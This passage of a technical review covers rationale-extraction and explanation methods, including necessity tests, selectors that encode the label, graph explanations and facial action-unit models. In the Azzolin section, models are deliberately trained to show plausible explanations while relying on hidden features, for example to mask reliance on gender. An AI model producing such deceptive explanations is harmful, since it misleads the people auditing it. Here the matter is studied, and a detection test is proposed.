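The average covers a random sample of the selected words. The sample size is 5% of the text's length, so a typical review in their beer data requires four or five extra runs.

Zhang and colleagues add 1 inside the logarithm to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The size of this constant affects the optimisation a good deal, although they state that it has no effect. They want to maximise the geometric mean of the scores, which is zero if any one word is unnecessary. Two words that score 0.8 and 0 therefore have a geometric mean of 0, while two that score 0.4 each have a geometric mean of 0.4. With the added 1, the average logarithms are 0.29 and 0.34, so an unnecessary word lowers the average only slightly.

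The added term also has no stop-gradient, so it trains both networks. The score can improve because the selector chooses more important words or because the predictor becomes more sensitive to losing any single word.

### When the necessity test exposes a shortcut

The beer example with a hidden brand shows what the test can detect. Suppose the smell and taste texts are both favourable, each counts as one unit, and the predictor gives the correct probability for any selection.

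| Rationale | Score of the smell text | Score of the taste text |
|---|---|---|
| Smell text only | 0.40 | – |
| Taste text only | – | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.14 | 0 |

If the rationale contains both the smell text and the taste text, the test correctly gives the taste text a score of zero, because removing it changes nothing. If the selector has chosen only the taste text, the score is well above zero, because the smell text is not there to replace it. The smell text would score higher, but the ordinary classification loss is already lower with the smell text for the same reason.

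The test cannot distinguish a cause of the label from an effect of it. In the example from Chang and colleagues, the smell text and the overall verdict each score 0.40 when selected alone and 0.09 when both are selected. The scores depend only on how well the features predict the label, so they cannot separate two features that predict it equally well. The score does identify the true causes in a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, but the irrelevant feature in that simulation adds no information once the causes are known.

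Repeated evidence causes a different problem. If a review calls the smell both "wonderful" and "fantastic", removing only one of the words may not change the prediction, so both appear unnecessary.

### Results for causal rationalization

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on beer reviews of up to 120 words. They used BERT in both networks and selected 10% of the words as rationales. Their ablation is VIB, an earlier method with the same length penalty but no necessity term. They also compared their method with four others, including FR, in which the selector and the predictor share an encoder. The table shows overlap F1.

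| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic design | 20.0 | 27.6 | 22.8 |
| Invariant Rationalization | 26.7 | 28.3 | 23.8 |
| VIB | 26.8 | 30.1 | 23.6 |
| Causal rationalization | 28.0 | 39.0 | 26.5 |
| FR, original settings | 23.7 | 28.0 | 22.4 |
| FR, lower learning rate | 26.3 | 35.4 | 31.8 |

The necessity term added 8.9 points for smell but only 1.2 for appearance and 2.9 for palate. When the researchers also encouraged unbroken phrases, the gains over VIB were 6.1, 11.4 and 2.9 points. Changing FR's learning rate alone improved its palate score by 9.4 points, enough to overtake causal rationalization. Zhang and colleagues added this result after finding that their original settings had put FR at a disadvantage.

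On hotel location, causal rationalization had an F1 of 36.9, compared with 35.3 for VIB. Another task was to identify patients with geographic atrophy, an eye disease, from the insurance claims of 40,000 patients. The methods were almost equally accurate on this task, and there were no human annotations to compare the rationales with.

A test with a planted shortcut gives the best evidence for the necessity term. Zhang and colleagues put a comma or a full stop at the start of each training and validation review, chosen to agree with the label 80% of the time. VIB selected 97.6% of the planted marks for smell and 23.2% for palate, compared with 37.9% and 3.0% for causal rationalization. On test reviews without the marks, causal rationalization was more accurate than VIB for smell (85.0% against 80.2%) but less accurate for palate (73.0% against 75.2%). Retuned versions of FR again had better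 overlap than causal rationalization for both aspects, though often with much lower accuracy.

The same experiments also show that a high necessity score does not guarantee that a method avoids shortcuts. FR had the lowest average score of all the methods on ordinary beer reviews, but it selected far fewer planted marks than VIB or the basic design. Causal rationalization had the highest score, as expected, because it is trained to maximise that score.

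### Removing the whole rationale from the full text

The 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues uses a different necessity test, called MRD, which can expose a shortcut even when the selector has missed the cause. It removes the whole rationale from the full text and measures how much the prediction changes. The selector maximises

KL(P(Y | X), P(Y | X without the rationale)).

In the beer example, a rationale that contains only the taste text now scores zero, because the smell text is still in the complement and the prediction stays at 90%. Removing the smell text lowers the prediction to 75.6%, for a score of about 0.07. A shortcut therefore scores no higher than an irrelevant word. With the usual objective, a penalty has to cancel the shortcut's advantage exactly. A penalty that is too weak leaves some of that advantage in place, and one that is too strong obscures the difference between causes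 and noise.

MRD still assumes that the label does not influence the text, so it would also reward selecting the overall verdict in the example from Chang and colleagues. Repeated evidence in a review is a problem for MRD too, because the prediction may not change until the selector has removed every instance.

With BERT and 10% of the words selected, MRD reached an F1 of 54.6 for appearance and 55.1 for smell, compared with published scores of 39.0 and 49.1 for causal rationalization. The appearance score had a large standard deviation of 8.8 points across runs. With smaller networks, MRD also beat the retrained basic design in all 18 beer and hotel settings, for example by 65.7 to 60.0 for appearance at 10%.

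## Shortcuts that the selector itself creates

The shortcuts described so far come from the data, as when beers that smell good also taste good. A selector can also create a shortcut where the data contain none. It processes the whole text before selecting any words, so it can infer the label and encode it for the predictor in its selection.

In their paper on d-separation, Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a negative review that describes a beer's smell as "stale cereal grains". If the selector includes a dash in every negative rationale and in no positive one, the predictor only has to check for a dash. Researchers call this failure degeneration. *This Reads Like That* (2023) describes "Trojan explanations", a related term for rationales that directly encode the label.

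Suppose every review contains a dash and half the reviews are negative. The presence of a dash in the text then carries no information about the label. But if the selector happens to pick the dash in 60% of negative reviews and 40% of positive ones, a dash in the rationale indicates a negative review 60% of the time. The predictor lowers its loss by learning this, and the selector can then lower the loss further by picking the dash more consistently. Eventually the dash may convey everything the selector can infer about the label from the full text. In the beer example with a hidden brand, that is 0.53 bits, the same amount as the smell text carries. The mutual-information objective therefore scores the dash and the smell text equally, and a length penalty favours the dash because it is shorter.

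Swapping complements does not expose the problem either. DIR and IGV replace the complement after the selector has chosen the rationale, so the dash stays in the rationale and the prediction stays the same. To detect the signal, a method would have to change the review's description of the smell and then rerun the selector.

### Why a stop-gradient does not close the channel

A stop-gradient, as used in RUBi and DIR, determines which modules learn from a loss. It does not change the values a module receives, so the dash is still in the predictor's input.

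An experiment in the d-separation paper shows how easily a predictor picks up such a signal. Liu and colleagues first trained the selector to include the first word of every positive review and omit it from every negative one. They stopped when the selector did this correctly for about 66%, 71% or 75% of reviews, then began normal training. They used palate reviews from the subset in which Lei and colleagues had weakened the correlations between aspects. With more preliminary training, the basic select-then-predict design's overlap F1 with human marks fell from 42.7 to 10.8 and then 8.8, while its accuracy rose from 83.9% to 87.6%.

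Blocking the gradient from the predictor to the selector after the preliminary training would not remove the signal. The predictor could still rely on whether the first word was selected, and in the last case that alone would make it right about 75% of the time.

### False correlations in clean data

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues argue that this can happen in any data set, even a clean one, so removing shortcuts from the data does not solve the problem. The selected rationales and their labels are samples from P(Z, Y | g), where g is the selector that chose them, but earlier methods treat them as samples from P(Z, Y). A pattern that is independent of the label in the original data can still depend on it in the rationales that g selects.

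Liu and colleagues ran their random-selection experiment on smell reviews from the cleaned beer data. They trained the selector only to keep 10% of each text, with no reward for accurate predictions. A predictor trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, while the full-text predictor reached about 58% on the same selections. They conclude that the selections contain little real sentiment and that the predictor trained on them had learned trivial patterns.

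The 58% may understate the sentiment in the selections, because the full-text predictor had never seen fragments in training. More importantly, the predictor trained on the selections did poorly on validation reviews. If the selector had marked positive and negative reviews consistently, the predictor could have used those marks on new reviews too. This selector had no reason to mark them that way, and the predictor probably memorised chance patterns in the training set. The experiment therefore shows that a predictor readily fits meaningless selections, which is how signalling can begin, but it does not show a selector signalling. It also supports the point about gradients, since the prediction loss never reached this selector.

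### Training the predictor against an attacker

To fix this, Liu and colleagues propose A2I, which adds a second selector, the attacker, that searches each text for words that make the predictor give a wrong answer. For example, if the predictor has learned that a full stop in the rationale means "positive", the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review. The attacker will have more trouble if the predictor relies on real praise of the smell, since this is hard to find in a negative review.

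Let g be the selector, a the attacker, f the predictor, and y′ a randomly chosen wrong label. The attacker minimises

CE(f(a(x)), y′),

where CE is the cross-entropy. The selector and predictor together minimise the usual loss CE(f(g(x)), y), and the predictor also minimises

CE(f(a(x)), uniform).

The last term in A2I trains the predictor to give every label the same probability when it sees the attacker's selection. It resembles the uniform-answer loss in IGV, but it applies to words that currently mislead the predictor rather than to everything the selector rejected.

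Training alternates between updating the selector and predictor and updating the attacker. While the predictor learns from the attacker's selection, a stop-gradient keeps that loss from changing the attacker, which would otherwise learn to pick harmless words. The method then freezes the selector and predictor and trains the attacker.

Real reviews often contain both praise and criticism, so the attacker will sometimes find real evidence for the wrong label. Liu and colleagues calculate what happens then. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews that contain a given positive phrase, and P₂ the share of negative reviews that contain it. The predictor's confidence that the phrase means "positive" settles at

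1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂).

This is at least 0.75 whenever the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, so the attacker cannot make the predictor ignore real evidence.

The same formula also applies to a full stop, which they do not discuss. If every review has one, P₁ and P₂ are both 1 and the confidence is 0.75, still well above the neutral 0.5. The attacker therefore makes signalling less effective but not useless. A full stop gives a loss of 0.29, while a phrase found in every positive review and a tenth of negative ones gives a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.05. The selector can lower its loss by switching to the phrase, if training finds it.

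In the experiments, an attacker trained alongside the basic design succeeded very often, which suggests that the predictor had learned patterns that also occur in reviews with the opposite label. With the uniform loss, the attacker's success rate fell to about 50%. The next table gives the overlap F1 between human marks and rationales that cover about 10% of the text. In FR, the selector and predictor share an encoder.

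| Data set | Basic design | Basic design with A2I | FR | FR with A2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer smell | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Beer palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Hotel location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| Hotel service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |

A2I also improved both methods at 20% and 30% on the beer data, so all 24 comparisons favour it. But each figure comes from a single run, so the size of any one gain is uncertain. The hotel figures for the basic design come from an older paper. When the same group retrained that design in 2024, it scored 43.1 on hotel service. Using that score would reduce the largest gain in the table from 13.6 points to 4.0. With BERT as the encoder, A2I raised FR's score on the three beer aspects by 7.2, 5.7 and 2.4 points. On GOOD-Motif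 graphs, it raised the basic design's score from 43.2 to 44.6, a gain of less than one standard deviation.

### Minimal conditional dependence

Two other methods from this group change the selector's objective. The d-separation paper proposes minimal conditional dependence (MCD), which tests whether the unselected part of the input still gives any information about the label once the rationale is known.

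D-separation is a rule for reading independence off a causal graph. Two variables are d-separated, and therefore independent, if the variables already known block every path between them. A known variable blocks a path if it is a link in a causal chain or a common cause. A common effect blocks a path unless it or something it causes is known.

In the beer example, taste text is connected to the smell label through the brand and the smell text:

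taste text ← brand → smell text → smell label.

Knowing the smell text blocks this path. The selector includes the dash in the rationale because it read the smell text, so the dash also adds no information about the label once the smell text is known. Liu and colleagues prove that the rationale d-separates the complement from the label exactly when it contains all the direct causes of the label. The full text always meets this condition, so they also need to limit the rationale's length.

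The proof assumes that the label does not affect the text. The paper considers this natural because annotators usually label existing texts. But BeerAdvocate users wrote the reviews and gave the scores themselves, so a score may well have influenced the wording.

To apply the criterion, MCD trains one predictor f on both rationales and full texts, and the selector minimises

KL(P(Y | X), P(Y | Z)),

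with the predictor's outputs in place of the true probabilities. A stop-gradient keeps the predictor's own classification loss from reaching the selector.

MCD differs less from the mutual-information objective than its derivation suggests. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) shows that choosing a selector to minimise MCD's divergence is equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy of the label given the rationale. With exact probabilities, MCD therefore ranks rationales just as mutual information does. It would also accept the dash, because a predictor that has learned the code can match the full-text prediction from the dash alone.

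MCD's protection probably comes from training the same predictor on full texts, where dashes occur with both labels. This makes the code harder to learn, though a predictor could still learn to treat a short rationale differently from a full review. Still, the protection works well in practice. In the test with the first word, MCD's F1 stayed between 61.4 and 63.1, while FR's fell from 63.4 to 51.0.

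The difference was even larger with pretrained encoders. With BERT on the cleaned appearance reviews, the basic design had an F1 of 14.7, compared with 29.8 for FR and 87.1 for MCD. The basic design had reached an F1 of 72.3 with a small recurrent network. A more powerful encoder may be better at inferring the label and fitting arbitrary codes, but Liu and colleagues also found that results with pretrained models depend heavily on tuning, and they call the cause "mysterious".

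### Treating shortcuts as noise

The group's 2024 criterion is MRD, the necessity test that scores a rationale by how much removing it changes the prediction. The next table compares the three criteria in the beer example with a hidden brand, using averages over all reviews, in bits, and assuming exact probabilities.

| Rationale | Mutual information (higher is better) | MCD (lower is better) | MRD (higher is better) |
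|---|---|---|---|
| Smell text | 0.53 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Taste text | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Irrelevant words | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |

The first two columns add up to 0.53 in every row, so they give the same ranking. Only MRD gives the taste text the same score as irrelevant words.

Liu and colleagues use this difference to argue that penalties for invariance or intervention are "merely remedial". Such methods keep the usual loss and add a penalty:

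L(Z) = L_MMI(Z) + λ · L_penalty(Z).

In the example, the usual loss is 0.47 for the smell text, 0.80 for the taste text and 1.00 for irrelevant words. Suppose the penalty is 1 for the taste text and 0 for everything else. With λ = 0.1, the taste text has a loss of 0.90, so a selector that starts with irrelevant words can still lower its loss by moving to the taste text. With λ = 0.5, the taste text has a loss of 1.30, so a selector that starts with the taste text can lower its loss by moving to irrelevant words. Only λ = 0.2 gives the two the same loss, and nobody knows this value in advance.

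However, the smell text has the lowest loss for all three values of λ, so the argument is about where training might get stuck and does not show that penalised objectives have the wrong optimum. The paper also cites MRD's lead of more than ten points over Inter-RAT in 14 of 18 settings as evidence of the limits of penalties. But the basic design, which has no penalty, also beat Inter-RAT in most of those settings, so the comparison mainly reflects Inter-RAT's weak results.

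MRD also gives the selector no incentive to signal to the predictor. The predictor never receives the rationale during training, so a code placed there has no effect. It does receive the complement, but the selector's objective favors an uninformative complement. However, predicting from the rationale alone, the purpose of the original design, requires training another predictor.

The table shows overlap F1 on beer reviews with their natural correlations, averaged over five runs.

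| Aspect, share of words selected | Basic design | MCD | MRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, 10% | 60.0 | 63.9 | 65.7 |
| Appearance, 20% | 73.5 | 82.3 | 84.1 |
| Smell, 10% | 43.5 | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| Smell, 20% | 67.7 | 72.8 | 73.6 |
| Palate, 10% | 52.4 | 53.1 | 63.5 |
| Palate, 20% | 47.0 | 50.5 | 54.1 |

MCD's largest reported gain over earlier methods is 13.7 points, against FR on smell at 10%. MRD beat MCD in all 18 beer and hotel settings, by 10.4 points on palate at 10% and by less than five points in the others. Most of the improvement over the basic design therefore came with MCD, even though its ideal objective is equivalent to the basic design's. This suggests that training the predictor on full texts matters more than the choice of criterion.

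### Signalling by leaving something out

A selector can also signal through what it omits. Ellinson and colleagues give the example of a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when it is below 20 °C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is warmer. The temperature always matters, because it determines which sales figures to use. Most models replace an unselected feature with zero, so if the selector leaves out the temperature on every warm day, the predictor can learn that zero means "warm". Accuracy stays the same and the rationale gets shorter, but on warm days the explanation makes temperature look irrelevant when it isn't.

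*Have We Learned to Explain?* proves that when a feature determines which formula produces the label, the usual objective allows a model to omit that feature at least as often as its most common case occurs. The paper tests this on artificial data in which the sign of one feature determines the formula. Both signs are equally common, so the model can omit the feature half the time. INVASE, an earlier method that trains the selector by reinforcement learning, identified the feature as important in about 51% of cases, and L2X, which uses Gumbel-Softmax, did so in about 58%. INVASE found between 83% and 90% of all important features on these tasks, and would have found at least 99.8% if it had never missed this one.

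REAL-X prevents this by training the predictor first, on randomly chosen subsets of the features. The pattern of missing features is then unrelated to the label, so the predictor cannot learn a code. REAL-X identified the feature every time. Training on random subsets is a stronger measure than a stop-gradient because it changes the predictor's training inputs. Its drawback is that the predictor has to handle every possible subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature.

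Hide&Seek keeps joint training but replaces each unselected feature with a value drawn at random from the data:

zⱼ = mⱼ · xⱼ + (1 − mⱼ) · x̂ⱼ.

Here xⱼ is the real value, x̂ⱼ the random one, and mⱼ a number between 0 and 1 that the selector sets. A random temperature looks like any other temperature, so the predictor cannot easily detect that the real one is missing. The method's median score for finding the feature was also 100%, and its average stayed above 99.4% when the researchers made the features strongly correlated. It was less reliable at finding important features in real credit-card records with artificial labels. On one of six such tasks, its F1 was 67, compared with 100 for INVASE.

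The random values are drawn separately for each feature, so they can form combinations that never occur in the data, and a predictor could learn to recognise these. Ellinson and colleagues found no sign of this in their experiments. It would probably be a bigger problem for text, where words drawn independently would make obvious nonsense.

### Graph explanations unrelated to the prediction

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of signalling in graph networks. In one of its artificial data sets, a graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the label. A selector can count the red and blue nodes, then choose the violet node for positive graphs and the green one for negative graphs. The predictor can then classify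 every graph correctly from that node's colour, even though the explanation never includes a red or blue node.

They prove that such a solution achieves the best possible loss for GSAT and four other methods. The proof does not cover DIR, which keeps a fixed share of the graph. But in their experiments, an unsuitable share could force DIR to encode the label in irrelevant nodes.

They also deliberately trained models to do this by adding a loss that rewards the selector for choosing designated irrelevant nodes, such as background patches in images of digits and a comma or full stop in sentences. The table gives test accuracy as a percentage.

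| Data set | GSAT, normal | GSAT, manipulated | DIR, normal | DIR, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 100.0 | 99.1 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Digits | 94.7 | 93.8 | 41.8 | 94.7 |
| Molecules (MUTAG) | 80.6 | 79.6 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| Sentences with added punctuation | 84.0 | 82.6 | 84.3 | 82.3 |

In all eight cases, the manipulated model's explanations matched the designated ones with an F1 above 92%, and accuracy never fell by more than two points. A developer could use this manipulation to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute such as gender. Azzolin and colleagues also trained models to display explanations that people would consider correct while relying on something else. The main measure of success in this field is overlap with human marks, but these results show that high overlap does not prove that a model uses the marked evidence.

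Tests that alter the graph and rerun the whole model can detect the problem only if they alter what its prediction depends on. For example, removing edges at random doesn't change the numbers of red and blue nodes, so the ideal signalling model gives the same answer and its explanation passes the test. Azzolin and colleagues found that most existing tests can miss such explanations, and they propose a test called EST that combines several kinds of change.

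Such explanations can also arise without any manipulation, and ordinary model selection may favour them. On the digits, DIR's accuracy rose from 41.8% to 94.7% when its selector learned to encode the label in the background, so a researcher choosing between the two versions by accuracy would pick the one with meaningless explanations.

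## Facial expressions: intervening on named muscle movements

Most of the methods so far depend on a selector's estimate of which features to hold fixed. Facial expressions are an easier case because psychologists have already named the features and proposed which ones belong to which emotion.

The names of the muscle movements come from the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks an expression down into action units (AUs), the visible changes that muscle activity produces in the face. In AU1, for example, a forehead muscle raises the inner eyebrows, according to *CalliFACS*, a version of the system for marmosets. The review *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response* notes that the system itself has no emotion labels. Those come from add-ons such as EMFACS, which defines happiness as AU6 (raised cheeks) plus AU12 (raised lip corners).

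*Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model, FACR, to rely on the action units (named muscle movements) that a causal graph lists for each emotion. FACR computes a number z_k between 0 and 1 for each unit k in an image of a face, then predicts the emotion from these numbers. A separate loss trains z_k to match labels for whether the unit is present. These numbers are the rationale, and an intervention sets one of them to zero while leaving the others unchanged.

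### The two losses

Let y be the model's score for an emotion and y′ its score after the intervention. The graph gives each causal unit a sign s, which is +1 if the unit supports the emotion and −1 if it counts against it. The sensitivity loss for a causal unit is

max(0, γ − s · (y − y′)).

It is zero only if removing the unit moves the score in the stated direction by at least the margin γ. For an irrelevant unit, the invariance loss is

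(y − y′)².

FACR averages each loss over the relevant units and minimises

classification loss + λ_a · action-unit loss + λ_s · sensitivity loss + λ_i · invariance loss.

The next table uses an invented graph and invented scores. The face has a happiness score of 3.0, and the margin is 1.

| Unit removed | Role in the graph | New score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU12, raised lip corners | Supports happiness | 1.2 | Sensitivity: 0 |
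| AU6, raised cheeks | Supports happiness | 2.6 | Sensitivity: 0.6 |
| AU15, lowered lip corners | Counts against happiness | 3.5 | Sensitivity: 0.5 |
| AU25, parted lips | Irrelevant | 2.2 | Invariance: 0.64 |
| AU2, raised outer eyebrows | Irrelevant | 3.1 | Invariance: 0.01 |

The average sensitivity loss is 0.37 and the average invariance loss is 0.33. Weighted as in the main pain experiment (λ_s = 0.5 and λ_i = 8), they add 0.18 and 2.6 to the total loss. Training on this face would therefore mainly teach the model to ignore parted lips.

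The sensitivity loss causes a problem when a causal unit is absent. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of the z_k. If AU6 has a weight of 2, removing it changes the score by 1.8 when z₆ is 0.9, but by 0.1 when z₆ is 0.05. The published algorithm applies the loss to every causal unit, present or not, so a face without raised cheeks has a loss of 0.9 although there is almost nothing to remove. Training can reduce this loss by raising z₆, which makes the unit estimate wrong, or by making the weight extremely large.

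### Where the graph comes from

For pain, Huynh and colleagues take the causal units from an established formula for pain intensity:

PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43.

This formula also defines the pain labels in their data, so the six units determine the label. For emotions, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the emotion from the units, with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero. Each remaining coefficient becomes an edge with the same sign in the graph. They estimate edges between units in a similar way and fill gaps from EMFACS.

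A regression finds units that help predict the label, and some of these units may be shortcuts. The unit labels used in the regression also came from an AI model, GPT-4V, so they contain errors.

The losses count only direct causes. If indirect causes counted, a wrong edge in the graph from AU25 (parted lips) to AU12 would make parted lips a cause of happiness. Excluding them also fits the intervention, because setting one z_k to zero leaves the other units unchanged, so an indirect effect cannot reach the prediction.

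Even a correct list of causes leaves out how they combine. If AU6 and AU7 are equally intense, removing AU6 doesn't change the PSPI score. The label is even less sensitive. Any score above zero counts as pain, so removing a unit changes the label only if none of the other five is present. Yet the sensitivity loss requires each unit to affect the model's score by the full margin. *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (2021) describes a more flexible approach, in which the researcher specifies the shape of a feature's effect and training matches the slope of the network's response to that shape.

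### Results on pain

The UNBC-McMaster pain archive contains 48,398 video frames of 25 people, and 17.3% of the frames show pain. Huynh and colleagues tested on one person at a time after training on the other 24. They measured agreement, the overlap between the units the model relies on for pain and the six in the formula. Sensitivity is how often removing a causal unit moves the score in the right direction, and invariance is how often removing an irrelevant unit leaves the score nearly unchanged. AUC measures how well the model ranks pain frames above the rest.

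| Training | Agreement | Sensitivity | Invariance | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the two losses | 0.081 | 0.431 | 0.607 | 0.828 |
| With both, λ_i = 2 | 0.660 | 0.658 | 0.318 | 0.789 |
| With both, λ_i = 8 | 0.569 | 0.589 | 0.911 | 0.794 |

At λ_i = 8, the losses raised agreement sevenfold and lowered AUC by 0.034, about a tenth of the control's advantage over guessing (0.5). However, the training and the agreement measure use the same six units. As Huynh and colleagues acknowledge, the result shows that the model's reliance on these units carries over to new people, but not that the method can discover them.

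The sensitivity of 0.589 is also modest, because if any movement counts, scores that moved at random would go in the right direction half the time. The researchers set aside no validation subjects, so they chose λ_i = 8 based on results from the same people as the final figures.

When trained on every fourth frame, the model had an AUC of 0.788 and an agreement of only 0.188. It was no more accurate than when trained on all the frames, and it relied much less on the right units.

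### What happens when the graph is wrong

Huynh and colleagues also trained FACR on photographs from AffectNet and tested it on Aff-Wild2, with six emotions and a neutral class. They compared the learned graph with a version that had its lists of units shuffled between emotions, and with a graph that used the EMFACS lists. Macro-F1 measures classification quality and weights each class equally.

| Training | Agreement with the graph | Share of chosen units present in the face | Macro-F1 |
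|---|---|---|---|
| Without the two losses | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Learned graph | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Shuffled graph | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| EMFACS graph | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

Agreement in the third row is measured against the unshuffled graph. The model's agreement with its own shuffled graph was 0.71, so FACR learns to follow whatever graph it receives. Macro-F1 was low throughout and slightly higher with the shuffled graph than with the others, so a researcher could not tell from classification scores alone that the graph was wrong.

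With the EMFACS graph, far more of the units the model relied on were actually present than with the learned graph. Most of this improvement came from the graph itself. Without the losses, the control reached 0.50 with the EMFACS graph and 0.27 with the learned graph. Adding the losses raised the EMFACS result to 0.59 but did not help with the learned graph.

Huynh and colleagues compare this version with EmoLA, a language model that names the units it detects in a face. In their results, FACR's units were present more often than EmoLA's overall (0.59 against 0.51), but less often for disgust (8% against 24%) and fear (10% against 15%, on only 24 frames). The disgust and fear results contradict their statement that FACR leads for every emotion.

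Lists like the EMFACS graph, which Huynh and colleagues call "verified", are only partly accurate. *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* (Snoek, Jack and colleagues, 2023) tested seven such mappings, including the one in the original coding manual. Western and East Asian participants named the emotion they saw in animated faces with random combinations of units. The mappings predicted their answers with an average score of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 0.88 is the estimated maximum for a model based on units. The mappings predicted disgust, fear and surprise better for Western participants, and happiness better for East Asian participants.

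These scores concern how people label a face, which may differ from what the person feels. A research review covered in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* concluded that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately reliable and specific facial patterns. A graph that is correct for annotators' labels may therefore be wrong for the emotions people feel.

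### Training the written explanation

FACR can also write a short explanation. After the first stage of training, Huynh and colleagues freeze the image encoder and the emotion classifier, then attach a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. They freeze the language model's weights too, and train only eight prompt vectors and the vectors for new tokens that represent action units. Freezing the encoder prevents the language loss from changing the z values, as a stop-gradient would. When they trained everything together, those changes made emotion recognition worse.

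Training the language model to name the units that were present did not make its explanations faithful. When the researchers set a unit's value to zero, the unit disappeared from the text only 6% of the time. They therefore add

β · min(z_k − ½, 0)

to the language model's score for the token that represents unit k. This has no effect if z_k is at least 0.5. With an invented β of 20 and z_k = 0.1, it subtracts 8, which makes the token about 3,000 times less likely relative to the others.

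With this rule, removing a causal unit removed it from the text 62% of the time, and removing an irrelevant unit left the causal units in the text 64% of the time. For comparison, Huynh and colleagues gave an untrained language model a list of the units and asked it for the emotion. Its answer changed in 57% of the cases where the graph required a change, and stayed the same in 72% of the cases where the graph required no change. They conclude that their method's advantage is a built-in link between image, units and text, rather than greater consistency.

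The rule makes an explanation unlikely to include action units that the model predicts are absent, but the units listed may not have affected the emotion prediction. One typical explanation lists AU26 (dropped jaw), AU12 and AU24 (pressed lips) as characteristic of happiness, but only AU12 belongs to the EMFACS pattern for that emotion. The emotion in the text always matches the prediction because the method copies it from the classifier.

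### CausalAffect: learning the graph during training

*CausalAffect* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) learns the graph and the classifier together. Each unit has its own vector, and extra losses reduce the information these vectors share with each other and with the whole image, such as the person's age or identity. An edge with a learned weight e between −1 and 1 connects each unit to each expression, and the model adjusts these weights for individual images. The model also learns edges between units.

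The intervention adds random noise to the unit vectors instead of setting them to zero. The strength of the noise depends on

m = σ(g · (|e| − θ)),

where σ is the sigmoid, g a fixed number and θ a learned threshold. With invented values of g = 10 and θ = 0.3, a unit with an edge of 0.8 has m = 0.99, and one with an edge of 0.1 has m = 0.12. The discrepancy loss scales the noise by m, so it mainly disturbs strongly connected units, and penalises the model if its output stays similar. The consistency loss scales the noise by 1 − m and penalises the model if its output changes.

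These losses resemble FACR's sensitivity and invariance losses, but the discrepancy loss does not specify a direction, so any large change satisfies it, even if disturbing the lip corners makes the model rate a smile as happier. The graph is also learned during the same training that it guides. If a shortcut gets a strong edge early, the discrepancy loss rewards the model for staying sensitive to it, much as swapping with a reversed split strengthens the shortcut in two-piece graphs.

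In the learned graph, the positive causes of fear are AU1, AU2, AU5 and AU10. Hu and colleagues compare these with five published lists, all of which include AU4 (lowered brows) and none of which include AU10 (raised upper lip). They cite a separate study in support of AU10. The graph matches the published lists better for the other emotions.

In an ablation on six data sets, adding the interventions raised scores by an average of 3.9 points when the unit vectors were separated, but by only 0.9 points when they were not. Separation alone made almost no difference. It makes sense that the interventions help more with separation, because noise in one unit's vector is a clean intervention only if the vector describes that unit and little else. However, the ablation measured recognition on ordinary test sets, so it does not show whether the interventions removed shortcuts.

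### What setting a unit to zero means

In FACR, z_k = 0 means that unit k is absent. The classifier has seen many faces with values near zero, so a single zero is not unusual, but the resulting combination of values may be. Hu and colleagues write that wrinkling the nose (AU9) mechanically raises the upper lip (AU10). If so, a strongly wrinkled nose without a raised lip would be nearly impossible, yet FACR creates this combination whenever it removes AU10 from a face with a strongly wrinkled nose. By contrast, a smile (AU12) without raised cheeks is ordinary, and one of the mappings that Snoek's team tested lists AU12 alone as a sign of happiness.

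Other methods change related features together. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes standard interventions, which affect only the final prediction, from propagating ones, which also update other named features. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), changing one feature affects everything downstream of it in a causal graph. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does this with categories, so switching off "animal" also switches off "dog". On faces, removing AU9 would also lower AU10. The resulting faces would be more plausible, but every wrong edge between units would affect the result. FACR avoids this problem by using only direct causes.

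A value of zero inside a network may also not mean that a feature is absent. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* by representing each named feature as a vector whose length indicates whether the feature is present, and by building the output layer so that a zero vector contributes nothing. When training needs a different value for a feature, the method draws one from a learned distribution instead of using an arbitrary number.

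They tested this on a simulated aircraft with four features, such as "climb" and "dive", two of which apply at any time. The two active features accounted for 94.5% of the measured effect on the controls, compared with 88.1% without the causal losses and 50.0% in an earlier model, the share expected if all four features had equal effects. In an ablation, mislabelling 10% of the data lowered the active features' share from 97.3% to 71.6%, although the model recognised the features about as accurately as before. FACR's noisy unit labels could cause a similar problem that recognition scores would not reveal.

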